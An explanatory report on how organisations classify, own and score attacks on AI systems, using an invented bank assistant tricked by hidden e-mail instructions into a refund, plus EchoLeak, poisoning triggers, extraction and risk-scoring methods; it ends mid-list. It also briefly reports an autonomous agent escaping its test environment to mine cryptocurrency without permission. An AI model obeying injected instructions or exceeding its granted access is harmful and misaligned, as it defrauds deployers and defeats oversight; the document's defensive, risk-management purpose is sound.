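# Attacks on AI systems as an operational risk: how organisations rank threats to their own models and test their defences

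## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and what operational risk means

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes an organisation's AI system misbehave, leak information or fail, or that copies it. Any organisation that runs such a system has to decide how much money and attention the threat deserves compared with fraud, fire, lawsuits and ordinary computer break-ins. Security engineers and risk managers share that decision, but the engineers have terms for methods of attack, while the risk managers have terms for losses, the measures that reduce them and the people accountable for them.

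Both vocabularies apply to an invented bank whose customer-service assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to read and write. The assistant reads incoming e-mail, looks up the sender's account and can issue refunds. A customer writes to complain about a card fee. Below the complaint, in white letters on a white background, the customer adds that a supervisor has already approved the claim, that the bank must pay 900 euros at once and that no clerk needs to see the message. A clerk would notice only the complaint, but the model processes all of the text and may act on the hidden part as though the bank had written it. The bank is usually called a deployer, because it uses AI in its business, and the company that trained the model is called the developer.

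### The attacks

Security specialists divide the harm into three kinds. Confidentiality is lost when someone learns what they should not, integrity is lost when data or a system's behaviour departs from what the owner intended, and availability is lost when the system is down or too slow to use. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes eleven types of attack and how each affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

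The customer's e-mail is a *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows them against its owner's wishes. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) attributes the underlying weakness to models' inability to reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious text in the data they process. In direct injection the attacker types the instructions in, as a Stanford student did to make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect injection the attacker plants them in a web page, file or e-mail for the system to find. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, allowed indirect injection through a single e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail to answer the user's question, it could collect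 private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers without the user clicking anything. EchoLeak threatened confidentiality, while the bank's refund is a failure of integrity because the assistant pays out money that nobody at the bank agreed to pay.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 users flooded it with racist and misogynistic messages. Within 24 hours Tay was producing similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Attackers can also poison a model less visibly, by training it to respond wrongly to a specific trigger. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce an experiment in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a poisoned model read it as a speed-limit sign. Such a model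 behaves normally without the trigger, so it can pass an ordinary accuracy check. The harm is again mainly to integrity. The bank would expose itself to poisoning if it retrained its assistant on old customer e-mails, because outsiders write those.

*Evasion* alters an input, not the model, so that the model gives a wrong answer, which is also a loss of integrity. In a well-known example, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus and the model labelled it an ostrich. The noise pushed the photograph across the line at which the model's answer changes, without giving the model any instruction. An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate the necessary change, and one who does not can search for it by trial and error. Smith and Ingram, both at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, doubt that real attackers will often bother with the mathematics,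 because they think an intruder who already has access to the surrounding computers can usually get the same result by more ordinary means.

Two other attacks take the model itself, and both are losses of confidentiality. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to copy its abilities. A rival could run thousands of made-up transactions through a bank's fraud-scoring service and train its own model on the scores. Developers use much the same method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when the model's owner hasn't permitted it. In *theft of weights*, an intruder copies the file of learned numbers that make up a model from a developer's server. The thief can then run the model, calculate evasion inputs exactly, or retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. Kiribuchi and colleagues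 leave this theft out of their eleven types because they assume that ordinary network security is already in place. That is reasonable for a guide to AI-specific techniques but awkward for a developer, whose weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. The risk doesn't apply to a bank that rents its model over the internet, because the bank doesn't hold the weights.

*Recovery of training data* also breaches confidentiality. Some techniques extract text that a model has memorised word for word. Others only establish whether a particular record was in the training set, but this can reveal sensitive information too. If a bank trained a model on customers who had defaulted on loans, an attacker who confirms that a person's record was in the set learns that the person defaulted.

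The last main kind is *tampering with supplied models or software*. Some model file formats allow code to run as soon as someone loads the file, and attackers upload malicious models to public sites. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Attackers also use ordinary software packages. In late 2022 an attacker published a package called torchtriton, the name of a genuine component of the AI library PyTorch. The standard installer installed the public copy instead of the real one, and the false package sent users' names, network addresses and system files to the attacker. Hostile code on an organisation's own machines can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

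Kiribuchi and colleagues also include rarer techniques, such as corrupting a model's numbers through faults in memory chips. One of their types, the energy-latency attack, directly affects availability. The attacker crafts inputs that force a model to do as much computation as possible. Enough of these inputs could slow the bank's assistant to a standstill or run up its computing bill.

Lists of attacks classify them differently, so two organisations facing the same threats can report different numbers of them. In their Japanese guide, Kiribuchi and colleagues name each attack by its technique, so "jailbreak", which describes a result (the model drops its safeguards), comes under prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks by what the attacker wants. Its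 index lists direct alteration of a model under availability, integrity and supply chain, while the Japanese guide has one entry for it. Industry catalogues use other groupings.

### Events that people confuse with attacks

If a survey asks a company whether it has had an "AI security incident", the company could truthfully answer yes after an attack on its AI system or after any of three other events.

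One is an *AI-enabled attack*, which uses AI against any target. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing fraudulent e-mails to the bank's staff has not attacked the bank's assistant, and could do the same to a bank with no AI. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates AI as a target from AI as a help to attackers. NIST does the same in a draft set of guidelines, though it draws the areas as overlapping circles. If the bank's customer had asked a chatbot to write the hidden instructions, for example, the e-mail would be both an AI-enabled attack and an attack on an AI system.

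Accidental failures have no attacker. The American property company Zillow lost around $300 million when its pricing model overvalued the houses it was buying in a fast-moving market, and it closed the programme in 2021. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures of this sort, such as plain inaccuracy, from their subject. A case from 2025 is harder to classify. The developers of an autonomous AI agent reported that it had got out of its test environment to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The result looked like a break-in, and NCSC-IE describes the episode alongside EchoLeak, but it was an accident by the definition above because no person set out to subvert the agent.

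Staff can also leak secrets by pasting them into a chatbot. Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT proprietary source code for help with debugging. Nobody tricked them, ChatGPT worked as its makers intended, and the AI system belonged to another company. CoSAI nevertheless discusses the incident in the same passage as prompt injection. That grouping makes sense for someone who has to protect secrets, but it is less useful for counting attacks or choosing what to spend money on, because a filter that catches hidden text in e-mail would not have helped Samsung, and staff training would not stop the bank's refund.

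### Operational risk and the risk register

Risk managers most often cite the definition of operational risk in the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* (2023), part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, which covers fines, damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

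The bank's refund fits easily. An outsider caused it, a system failed, and the bank had no process for checking the payment. If the assistant had also revealed another customer's statement, a regulator's fine for that would count as well. The business of customers who read about the affair and moved their accounts would not. For a developer the exclusions cut deeper, because much of the damage from stolen weights is the loss of a lead over competitors, and that is strategic. The Basel Committee has since softened the edge for banks: the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines, asks them to take strategic and reputational risks into account "where appropriate". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project behind the draft guidelines, treats attacks on AI systems and AI-enabled attacks as separate sources of operational risk. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence,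 where it used to write "AI".)

An organisation records its risks in a risk register, which lists each risk with its score, its owner and the controls that apply. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), also from NIST, recommends that each entry describe a chain of events: who or what poses the threat, which weakness it uses, what it affects and what harm follows. The bank's entry might look like this.

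| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | An outsider hides instructions in an e-mail; the assistant cannot tell them from the bank's own; the bank pays refunds it does not owe |
| Inherent risk | High |
| Controls | A filter removes invisible text from e-mail; a clerk approves every refund above 200 euros |
| Residual risk | Low |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Last control test | None |

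Inherent risk is the risk without any controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains with controls in place. Quinn and colleagues observe that an enterprise has usually already taken at least small steps to reduce risk, so they mostly use the term "current risk", which allows for those steps. One bank may therefore base its starting score on an assistant with no protection, while another scores an assistant that already has some.

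A control is any measure that makes a loss less likely or smaller, such as a piece of software or a rule for clerks. A control test checks whether the control is well designed and whether it works in use. Clerks may follow their rule and get a signature on every refund above 200 euros, but the rule is still badly designed if an attacker can ask for five refunds of 190. The filter may be well designed but switched off. In the bank's entry, the reduction from "high" to "low" depends entirely on two controls that nobody has checked. The register template that Quinn and colleagues offer has columns for the cost and description of each response to a risk but no separate column for a test, although organisations can add one.

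The risk owner is the person accountable for keeping the risk within the limits the organisation has set. For the bank's assistant, that could be the head of customer service, whose department uses it, or the chief information security officer (CISO). CoSAI reports that many organisations struggle to say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision.

### Who does what

Security teams find and stop attacks. At the bank, they would run the e-mail filter, watch the assistant for odd behaviour and cut off its access to refunds if something went wrong. Some organisations also have a red team, which attacks a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. Risk teams make sure the organisation records and scores the risk and reports it to senior managers and the board. They do not usually catch attackers, and they depend on other people for most of what they know about the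 technology.

The Basel Committee sets out a stricter division for banks, which it calls the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit, so customer service would identify the risk in its own assistant, put controls in place and assess whether they work. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of the risk, challenges the unit's assessment and must be able to show evidence of that challenge. The third is independent assurance, usually the internal auditors, who review the work of the other two.

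Each line needs information from the one before. If customer service writes "low" in the register, the risk team can ask why, but it can judge the answer only if someone has tested the assistant with an e-mail containing hidden instructions and recorded the result. The Basel Committee also notes that banks typically log near misses along with losses. An e-mail that the filter caught would belong in that log, provided the security team recognised it as an attack and told the risk team.

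## Where an attack on an AI system goes in a company's risk categories

The register entry for the bank's assistant has a description, an owner and two scores, but no category yet. Large organisations sort their risks into a fixed set of categories, called a risk taxonomy, so that they can add up similar risks and compare one year with the next. The category also matters to the people who defend the assistant, because it often determines which department is responsible for the risk and pays to reduce it.

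### Cause, event and consequence

Operational risk managers break a loss into a cause, an event and an impact. They often draw this as a bow tie, with several causes leading to one event in the middle and several impacts spreading out from it. ORX, a membership association of banks, insurers and other financial firms, publishes categories for all three as a reference for firms to adapt. The *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2019) draws on the taxonomies of 60 member firms. The *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) uses information from 50 firms.

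In the bank's case, the causes include a dishonest customer, a model that cannot separate instructions from other text, and a refund process that let the payment through. The event is the payment of 900 euros that the bank did not owe. The consequences include the lost money and possibly questions from a regulator.

Firms classify a loss by the event, which ORX identifies by asking, "What happened to trigger this operational risk loss?" An ordinary burglary has one answer, but the refund has several true ones: a customer cheated the bank, an outsider took control of the assistant, and the assistant approved something it should have refused. Prompt injection is the method behind all three, so it belongs on the cause side of the bow tie. That is why people have trouble finding it in a list of events.

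### Filing the refund under the European rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, has published a taxonomy detailed enough to classify the refund line by line. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025) keeps the Basel Committee's seven event types and divides them into 26 narrower categories. A bank must assign each loss to one event type and one category, choosing the most relevant where several fit. According to the EBA's page *Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk loss*, the European Commission has the final draft and the rules do not apply yet.

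The bank would first consider intent. The customer meant to defraud it and no employee took part, so the event type is external fraud. The loss can't go in the category for faulty models, because that category belongs to an event type that covers only losses "other than fraud". This holds even though the EBA notes under that category that an error by an AI system could count as model risk.

External fraud includes one category for fraud by the bank's own clients and another for theft or malicious manipulation of data, for instance in a cyber-attack. Client fraud seems the better fit here because the customer hid text in an e-mail but altered none of the bank's records. Someone with a security background could reasonably disagree and classify the hidden text as manipulated data.

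The bank then adds attributes, which practitioners call flags, to mark features that cut across categories. One loss can carry several flags. The refund would get the flag for retail business and probably the one for cyber-attacks, since the definition of the latter includes unauthorised use of an asset. If the bank rents its model, the flag for third-party risk may also apply. The bank cannot use the flag for model risk, because the EBA bars it from external-fraud losses. The EBA has no flag for AI, so the record would show a cyber-related fraud by a retail client but not that a language model had approved the payment.

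The 900-euro refund might not count towards the annual loss figure that larger EU banks must calculate. That figure includes only losses of at least 20,000 euros (100,000 in some cases) and excludes any loss that the bank recovers in full within five working days. The bank would have to treat 23 such refunds as one event to reach the lower threshold.

### What the filing changes

A bank can use other categories in its own register. According to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025), firms that have adopted the ORX event types can mostly derive the EBA's categories from them. Companies outside banking can choose any categories. The invented bank therefore has at least five places to record the refund. No rule fixes the arrangements below, but they follow from each department's purpose.

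| Filed as | Likely owner and budget | Controls the entry counts | What the entry tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | CISO; security budget | Hidden-text filter, monitoring of the assistant | The clerk's approval of larger refunds |
| External fraud | Head of fraud prevention; fraud budget | Approval limits, checks for repeated claims | The filter, and attacks that leak data without taking money |
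| Third-party failure | Supplier-risk team; purchasing budget | Contract terms, the developer's assurances | The bank's own decision to let the assistant pay refunds |
| Model risk | Model-validation team; its testing budget | Accuracy checks before launch, monitoring for decline | A deliberate attacker, if validators test only with ordinary e-mail |
| AI risk | AI committee or a senior executive; AI programme budget | AI policy, approval of each new use | What the fraud team already knows about the customer |

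Of these categories, third-party failure fits the refund least well. The developer's model had the flaw, but every current language model has it to some degree, and the bank connected the model to its payment system. The category would better fit a malicious package that reached the bank through a supplier.

Two departments can count the same loss twice when each records its own part of an attack. Suppose the security team expects hijacked assistants to cost the bank 40,000 euros a year, and the fraud team expects false refund claims to cost 100,000, a figure that already includes claims made through the assistant. A risk manager who adds the entries reports 140,000 euros when the right total is 100,000. Controls can also be counted twice. If both teams lower their risk scores because of the same e-mail filter, both scores will be too low when the filter is switched off.

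The opposite mistake, where neither team deals with the attack, is harder to notice. The fraud team may assume that anything involving a language model belongs to security, while security looks for intruders and sees only a genuine customer who sent an e-mail. ORX has found a similar problem with suppliers. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports, from data that were still partial, that when its members first filed their losses under the new taxonomy, many important risks, including third-party risk, showed up only once firms used the narrower categories and flags.

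### How financial firms have decided

Most banks have fitted AI into their existing risk categories, according to Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, a report that applies the ORX taxonomy to AI in banking. Deloitte, which sells advice on risk, bases this finding on "current industry trends" and doesn't say how many banks it covers. The report also argues that some risks are specific to AI and do not fit naturally into any of ORX's top-level categories. It counts prompt injection among these, along with hallucination (a model's confident invention of false statements) and people's tendency to credit AI with human qualities.

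The argument is not fully convincing for prompt injection. Deloitte warns elsewhere in the report that existing cybersecurity controls such as firewalls may miss prompt injection, which sounds like an information security problem. The exercise with the EBA's rules suggests a different difficulty, because the refund fits several categories quite well but none of them records that AI was involved.

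Banks also disagree about who should manage AI risk. *Banks split over AI risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialised teams and another that treats it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee. A model team can work out how the assistant responds to odd e-mails, but it may need senior leaders to take away the assistant's power to pay refunds.

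The same disagreement affects how the industry ranks its risks. AI risk received only a handful of write-in votes in Risk.net's annual poll in 2025, then entered the list at fifth place in 2026, according to *Top 10 op risks 2026*. For several years before that, AI had appeared in the poll as a cause that made other risks worse, especially cyber threats, third-party risk and execution errors. *Top 10 op risks* reports that firms are still split over whether AI is a standalone risk or a driver of others. Information security came first for the fifth year in a row, and *Top 10 operational risks for 2026* discusses AI there too, as a technology that makes attacks smarter and harder to detect. AI-enabled attacks therefore add to information security risk, while a respondent worried about attacks on the bank's own AI assistant could have voted for either information security or AI risk.

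AI is less prominent in ORX's surveys. ORX's *Top Risk Review H1 2026*, which had more than 300 respondents, ranked information security first, followed by third party, technology, data management and business continuity. AI could not be ranked because the review uses the 16 top-level event types in ORX's taxonomy, which do not include AI. It appears in the commentary instead, as something that creates new weaknesses and helps criminals.

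A second ORX survey, *Operational Risk Horizon in 2026*, covers risks further in the future. In it, 47 banks, insurers and asset managers ranked 11 categories of emerging risk. The top five were cybercrime, technology and digital strategy, supply chain, disruption of business services, and data. AI is spread across these categories. Its malicious use comes under cybercrime, uncertainty about it under technology, and the effects of AI-driven models under data. Because respondents to the different polls chose from different lists, AI's fifth place in one poll and its absence from the top five in the others do not show that they disagree about the danger.

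The insurer Allianz (2026) surveys companies well beyond finance for its annual Risk Barometer. The 3,338 respondents, from 97 countries and territories, could each pick up to three risks. AI rose from tenth place to second, with 32% choosing it, ten percentage points behind cyber incidents. The AI category is very wide. Allianz's examples are implementation challenges, liability, and misinformation or disinformation. Respondents also mentioned failed systems, breaches of new regulations and biased decisions, and Allianz's head of risk consulting brought up employment and a possible AI bubble.

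None of the three examples in the label is an attack on a company's own AI system. Allianz's other category, "cyber incidents", lists cyber crime, malware and data breaches as examples, and a respondent thinking of stolen models or hidden instructions might well have chosen it instead. A manager who cites the 32% to win money for defences against prompt injection is using a figure about other risks.

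### The case for a separate category, and against it

If AI has its own risk category, it gets a line in the report to the board and usually a person who must explain it. Deloitte recommends that banks write AI risks explicitly into their taxonomies and assign each an owner, though they could do so without a new top-level category. The Basel table of losses, reproduced for Saudi banks in SAMA's *Detailed loss event type classification*, puts damage from hacking under external fraud. Many banks found the Basel table too limited. When ORX surveyed 44 large financial firms in 2018, 90% were already using more than the Basel event types. The leading firms had about twice as many top-level categories because they had promoted the risks that worried them most, according to ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy*. The list that came out of this work included information security as a category,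 and AI could be added in the same way.

The main objection to an "AI risk" category is that AI is a technology, whereas the other categories describe types of event. The category would hold the bank's refund, Zillow's losses from overpriced houses and a lending model that discriminates against some applicants, which have different causes and controls. Each loss would also fit an older category, so the firm would have to decide every time which category to use.

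The EBA, by contrast, removed the category for cyber losses from its scheme because such losses can arise under many event types, and added the cyber flag in its place. According to Deloitte, the EBA and other bodies hold that AI amplifies existing risks and is not an entirely new category. ORX points out that any change to a taxonomy is also expensive, because firms build their taxonomies into self-assessments, reports, warning indicators and even committee structures.

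Flags let a bank count AI losses without moving them to a different risk category. ORX (2022) defines flags as voluntary extra data, separate from the classification of cause, event or impact, and ORX has one for AI and machine learning. The bank could file the refund as external fraud, add the flag, and later find every loss that involved AI. European banks may want something similar for their official loss data. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* quotes experts who expect the EBA's flags to help track AI, but the EBA's list has no AI flag. Banks would have to devise their own, which would make their figures hard to compare.

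An AI flag alone doesn't separate attacks on AI systems from other incidents involving AI. It would cover the refund, but also Zillow's accident and perhaps a criminal's use of a cloned voice to fool a clerk. Requiring a cyber flag as well would exclude Zillow's accident but might still include the cloned voice. To isolate attacks on its own AI systems, a bank also needs to record whether the AI system was the target. Staff must know enough about the incident to set the flag. A fraud investigator who sees only a false claim and a payment may never learn that no human approved the payment.

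For attacks, the flag still looks better than a new category. It keeps the refund case with the people who understand refund fraud, and the firm can name an owner for the assistant in the register whatever the category. A new category makes more sense for a firm where nobody is responsible for AI.

### The security teams' catalogues

Security teams have their own taxonomies, which now describe attacks in much more detail than anything a risk department uses. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics and 66 techniques. In November there were 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by Vectra AI, which sells security software.

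Those totals are already out of date, because MITRE now issues a new release every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies, including JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds, had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by April 2026. Users can also filter techniques by the evidence behind them, for example to separate out those that have worked only in research. That would help a risk manager, because the list alone does not show how many of the techniques criminals use.

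The best-known shorter list comes from OWASP, a community that writes free guidance on software security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) appeared in August and covers applications that run on large language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing power, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in the stores of encoded text that a model searches, and output that other software accepts without checking. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), whose sponsors include security vendors, drew on expert opinion and thousands of recorded incidents.

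The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The edition's index lets other documents refer precisely to a single attack.

The bank can use any of the three to describe the hidden instructions in the customer's e-mail, but not to decide where to file the loss, because that depends on what the instructions achieved. The EBA's category is client fraud if they obtain a refund, data theft or a privacy breach if they obtain another customer's statement, and a system failure if they make the assistant stop working. One category can also cover different kinds of attack. Client fraud would include the hidden instructions, a photograph of a cheque altered to deceive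 a scanning model, and a forged paper receipt that no AI system processed.

The OWASP list is also difficult for risk managers to use because it mixes attack methods, weaknesses and results. For example, prompt injection is a method, excessive agency (a system having more power to act than it needs) is a weakness, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. The bank's refund belongs under both prompt injection and excessive agency, so counting incidents by entry would count it twice. Misinformation is also on the list, but it may involve no attacker, since a model can produce it on its own.

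Even MITRE splits the subject across several frameworks, which a bank then has to combine. It has a separate framework for fraud, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that ATT&CK, its general catalogue of computer attacks, gained both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in October. An analyst tracing the refund might therefore consult ATLAS for the injection and the fraud framework for what the customer did with the money.

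Model extraction is hard to classify by either its method or the loss it causes. A rival that copies the bank's fraud-scoring model takes something valuable, and the EBA's category for data theft covers a bank's proprietary data. But the rival only collects answers that the service was built to give, without accessing any files. The loss, a weaker competitive position, may also be strategic and therefore outside operational risk.

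The OWASP project has published a crosswalk that links its guidance to security, risk and compliance frameworks. This can help a bank find the relevant controls, but no crosswalk can assign a loss to an event category in advance, as the refund example shows. The bank can instead record external fraud as the event in its register and, in a field beside it, the ATLAS technique as the method. The fraud team could then add up losses and the security team could count attacks from the same entries.

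## How the likelihood and cost of an attack are scored

The register entry for the bank's assistant rates the inherent risk "high" and the residual risk "low". Nearly every method of choosing such ratings combines an estimate of how likely an attack is with an estimate of the harm it would do. An analyst using the roughest method scores each from 1 to 5, while the most precise method requires estimates of how many attacks will succeed in a year and what each will cost. A manager can compare the resulting estimate of yearly losses with the price of a control, but the calculation needs facts that few organisations have about their AI systems.

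### The likelihood-by-impact grid

To use the grid, an analyst gives a risk one rank for likelihood and another for impact, then multiplies them. With ranks from 1 to 5, the score runs from 1 to 25. A group of managers can do this in a meeting without any data, which is the grid's main attraction.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies the grid to a healthcare assistant that runs on a language model and draws on patients' records. It starts with an attacker's possible goals, such as interfering with medical procedures, and then lists the ways to achieve them. Each likelihood rank depends on how much the attacker must know about the organisation and how technically difficult the attack is. Where several routes lead to the same harm, the easiest one determines the rank.

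The easiest way to cause the misdiagnosis of a critical illness was direct prompt injection, which needs no medical knowledge or special access. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated the likelihood of this threat as 4 ("likely") and its impact as 5 ("catastrophic"), for a score of 20. Corrupted advice on medication scored 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and mixing one patient's information with another's 9.

These ranks depend heavily on judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi assign a likelihood of 5 to attacks that are trivial or already seen in the field. Their description of prompt injection comes close to that, as they call it easy and visible in real deployments. A 5 would have raised its score from 20 to 25. They planned to ask clinicians and security specialists to check the method, but had not yet done so.

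Multiplying ranks is also questionable, because a rank shows order and not size. A bank might use "rare" for one attack in a hundred years and "likely" for ten a year. The second rate is 1,000 times the first, but their ranks on the grid are 1 and 4. A frequent nuisance (5 × 2) and an unlikely disaster (2 × 5) both score 10, although a bank could reasonably put up with small false refunds every week and still pay a lot to avoid a rare leak of every customer's records.

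### The OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP, the community behind the top-ten list, also has a rating method that uses averages instead of ranks. It calculates the likelihood of an attack as the average of eight factors, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) list in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. Four factors describe the attacker's skill, motive and opportunity, and the number of people who could attempt the attack. The other four describe how easy the weakness is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and how hard an intrusion is to detect.

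Impact is the average of a technical part, which covers harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a business part, which covers money, reputation, legal breaches and privacy. The analyst multiplies likelihood by impact to get a score and reads a label from a table. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. High likelihood with high impact is labelled "critical".

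*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 52 threats to systems built on language models, rating each factor from 0 to 9. One of the threats is the theft of the digital keys that give software access to a system. Its eight likelihood ratings, which include a 9 for motive and a 3 for ease of exploitation, average 7.1. Its four technical impact ratings average 6.3. The score, calculated from the unrounded averages, is 44.5, which is labelled "critical".

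The extra questions make an analyst explain a rating, but each answer is still an opinion. Averaging can also hide serious harm. Moia and colleagues rated four kinds of technical impact and left out business impact because it varies between companies. If an attack does the worst possible damage to integrity and no other kind of damage, as the bank's refund nearly does, its average is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, which counts as low.

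Mansour Bahar and Wazan define skill level as the expertise an attack needs, and a higher score for it raises the estimated likelihood. Taken literally, this definition rates a difficult attack as more likely than an easy one.

### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of software flaws, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the papers on language models still mostly use version 3.1 because public databases of flaws do.

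The analyst doesn't choose numbers. For each factor there are two to four permitted answers, and each answer has a fixed weight. The first group of factors describes how easy the flaw is to exploit: from where an attacker can reach it, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The second group rates the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high. For an attack that stays within one system, the formulas are:

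- Exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × access rights × user action
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Score = exploitability + impact, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

In the bank refund example, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), it needs no access rights (0.85), and no clerk has to act (0.85). Exploitability is therefore 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. If the analyst rates the harm to integrity as high (0.56) and the harm to confidentiality and availability as none, impact is 3.60 and the score is 7.5, or "high". If the analyst rates the harm to integrity as low (0.22) instead, the score is 5.3, or "medium".

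CVSS measures how bad a flaw is, which is only part of what a risk register needs. The score would be the same for a refund of 900 euros or 90,000 if the analyst gave both the same integrity rating. It also doesn't measure how many people try the attack or how often it works. An analyst can adjust the score with optional factors, such as whether attack code is available and how much the organisation depends on the system, but none of them is an amount of money or a success rate.

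Moia and colleagues also scored their 52 threats with CVSS. The two methods gave the same label to 29 threats and different labels to 23. The theft of access keys, for example, was "critical" under OWASP but "medium" under CVSS, with a score of 5.8. Part of the difference comes from the factors each method includes. CVSS lowers a score when the attack needs a user to act, a factor OWASP leaves out, and OWASP raises a score when the attacker has a strong motive. Moia and colleagues warn that their scores are interpretations, to be used as references rather than exact measurements. Companies that rank their threats with different methods may spend their money on different threats.

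### Whether these scores suit attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether established scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from research papers, eight of each of seven types: jailbreaks with knowledge of the model's internals, jailbreaks without it, prompt injection, evasion, extraction, inference about training data, and poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS, the OWASP rating, DREAD (an older Microsoft method that averages five ratings out of 10), and SSVC (a decision tree that gives a level of urgency instead of a number).

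Experts would have needed months to score 56 attacks under four scoring systems, so the researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity instead. They averaged the models' answers and reviewed the reasoning. When a model seemed to have misinterpreted a factor, they questioned it until its answer changed. For example, GPT-4o first rated one group of jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality, then added integrity after a leading question.

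They first tried this procedure on nine ordinary software flaws that already had official scores. The models' CVSS answers matched the official ones completely for seven of the nine. Their SSVC answers matched completely for only one, although most mismatches were in a single factor. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the official scores may have been in the models' training data.

The scores did little to distinguish the 56 attacks. CVSS rated 55 of them as possible over a network, and most needed no access rights and no action by a user. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, and within five of the seven attack types they varied by less than 10% of their average. SSVC put 47 of the attacks in its most urgent class, "immediate", which is little help to a team deciding what to fix first.

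The attack closest to the bank's case is an indirect injection. It was rated "medium" (5.9) under CVSS, "high" under DREAD and OWASP, and "immediate" under SSVC.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and that new ones should fit language models better. Their evidence only partly supports this. They measured how much each factor varied, but a factor can be accurate without varying. If nearly every attack on a chatbot arrives over a network, a scoring system should give nearly all of them the same value for that factor. Final scores also varied more than some of the factors did. The eight prompt injections scored between 5.9 and 9.3 under CVSS. The researchers could not test whether the rankings were wrong because they had no record of which attacks did the most harm.

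All four scoring systems leave out how often an attack succeeds. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's most useful suggestion for a risk manager is to add this success rate, though they acknowledge that it is hard to measure. The rate for prompt injection varies with how the attacker carries it out, and a jailbreak that fails once may work after many attempts.

### Attack trees

An attack tree breaks an attack into steps. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below show the ways to reach it. At some points the attacker needs to complete only one of several steps, and at others all of them. An attack–defence tree also shows which steps each control would hinder.

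Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, combined such trees with CVSS for the same kind of healthcare assistant. They gave each step the exploitability score of a similar known software flaw. They used the score of the easiest option where the attacker has a choice, and the score of the hardest step where the attacker must complete several. They added impact only at the goal, so that the same harm is not counted at every step.

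One of their paths leads from prompt injection to interference with medical procedures. The attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, and there are five ways to do so:

- take over a user's computer (3.89)
- steal a user's login (2.84)
- be a malicious user with a genuine account (2.84)
- intercept web traffic (2.22)
- steal an access key (2.07)

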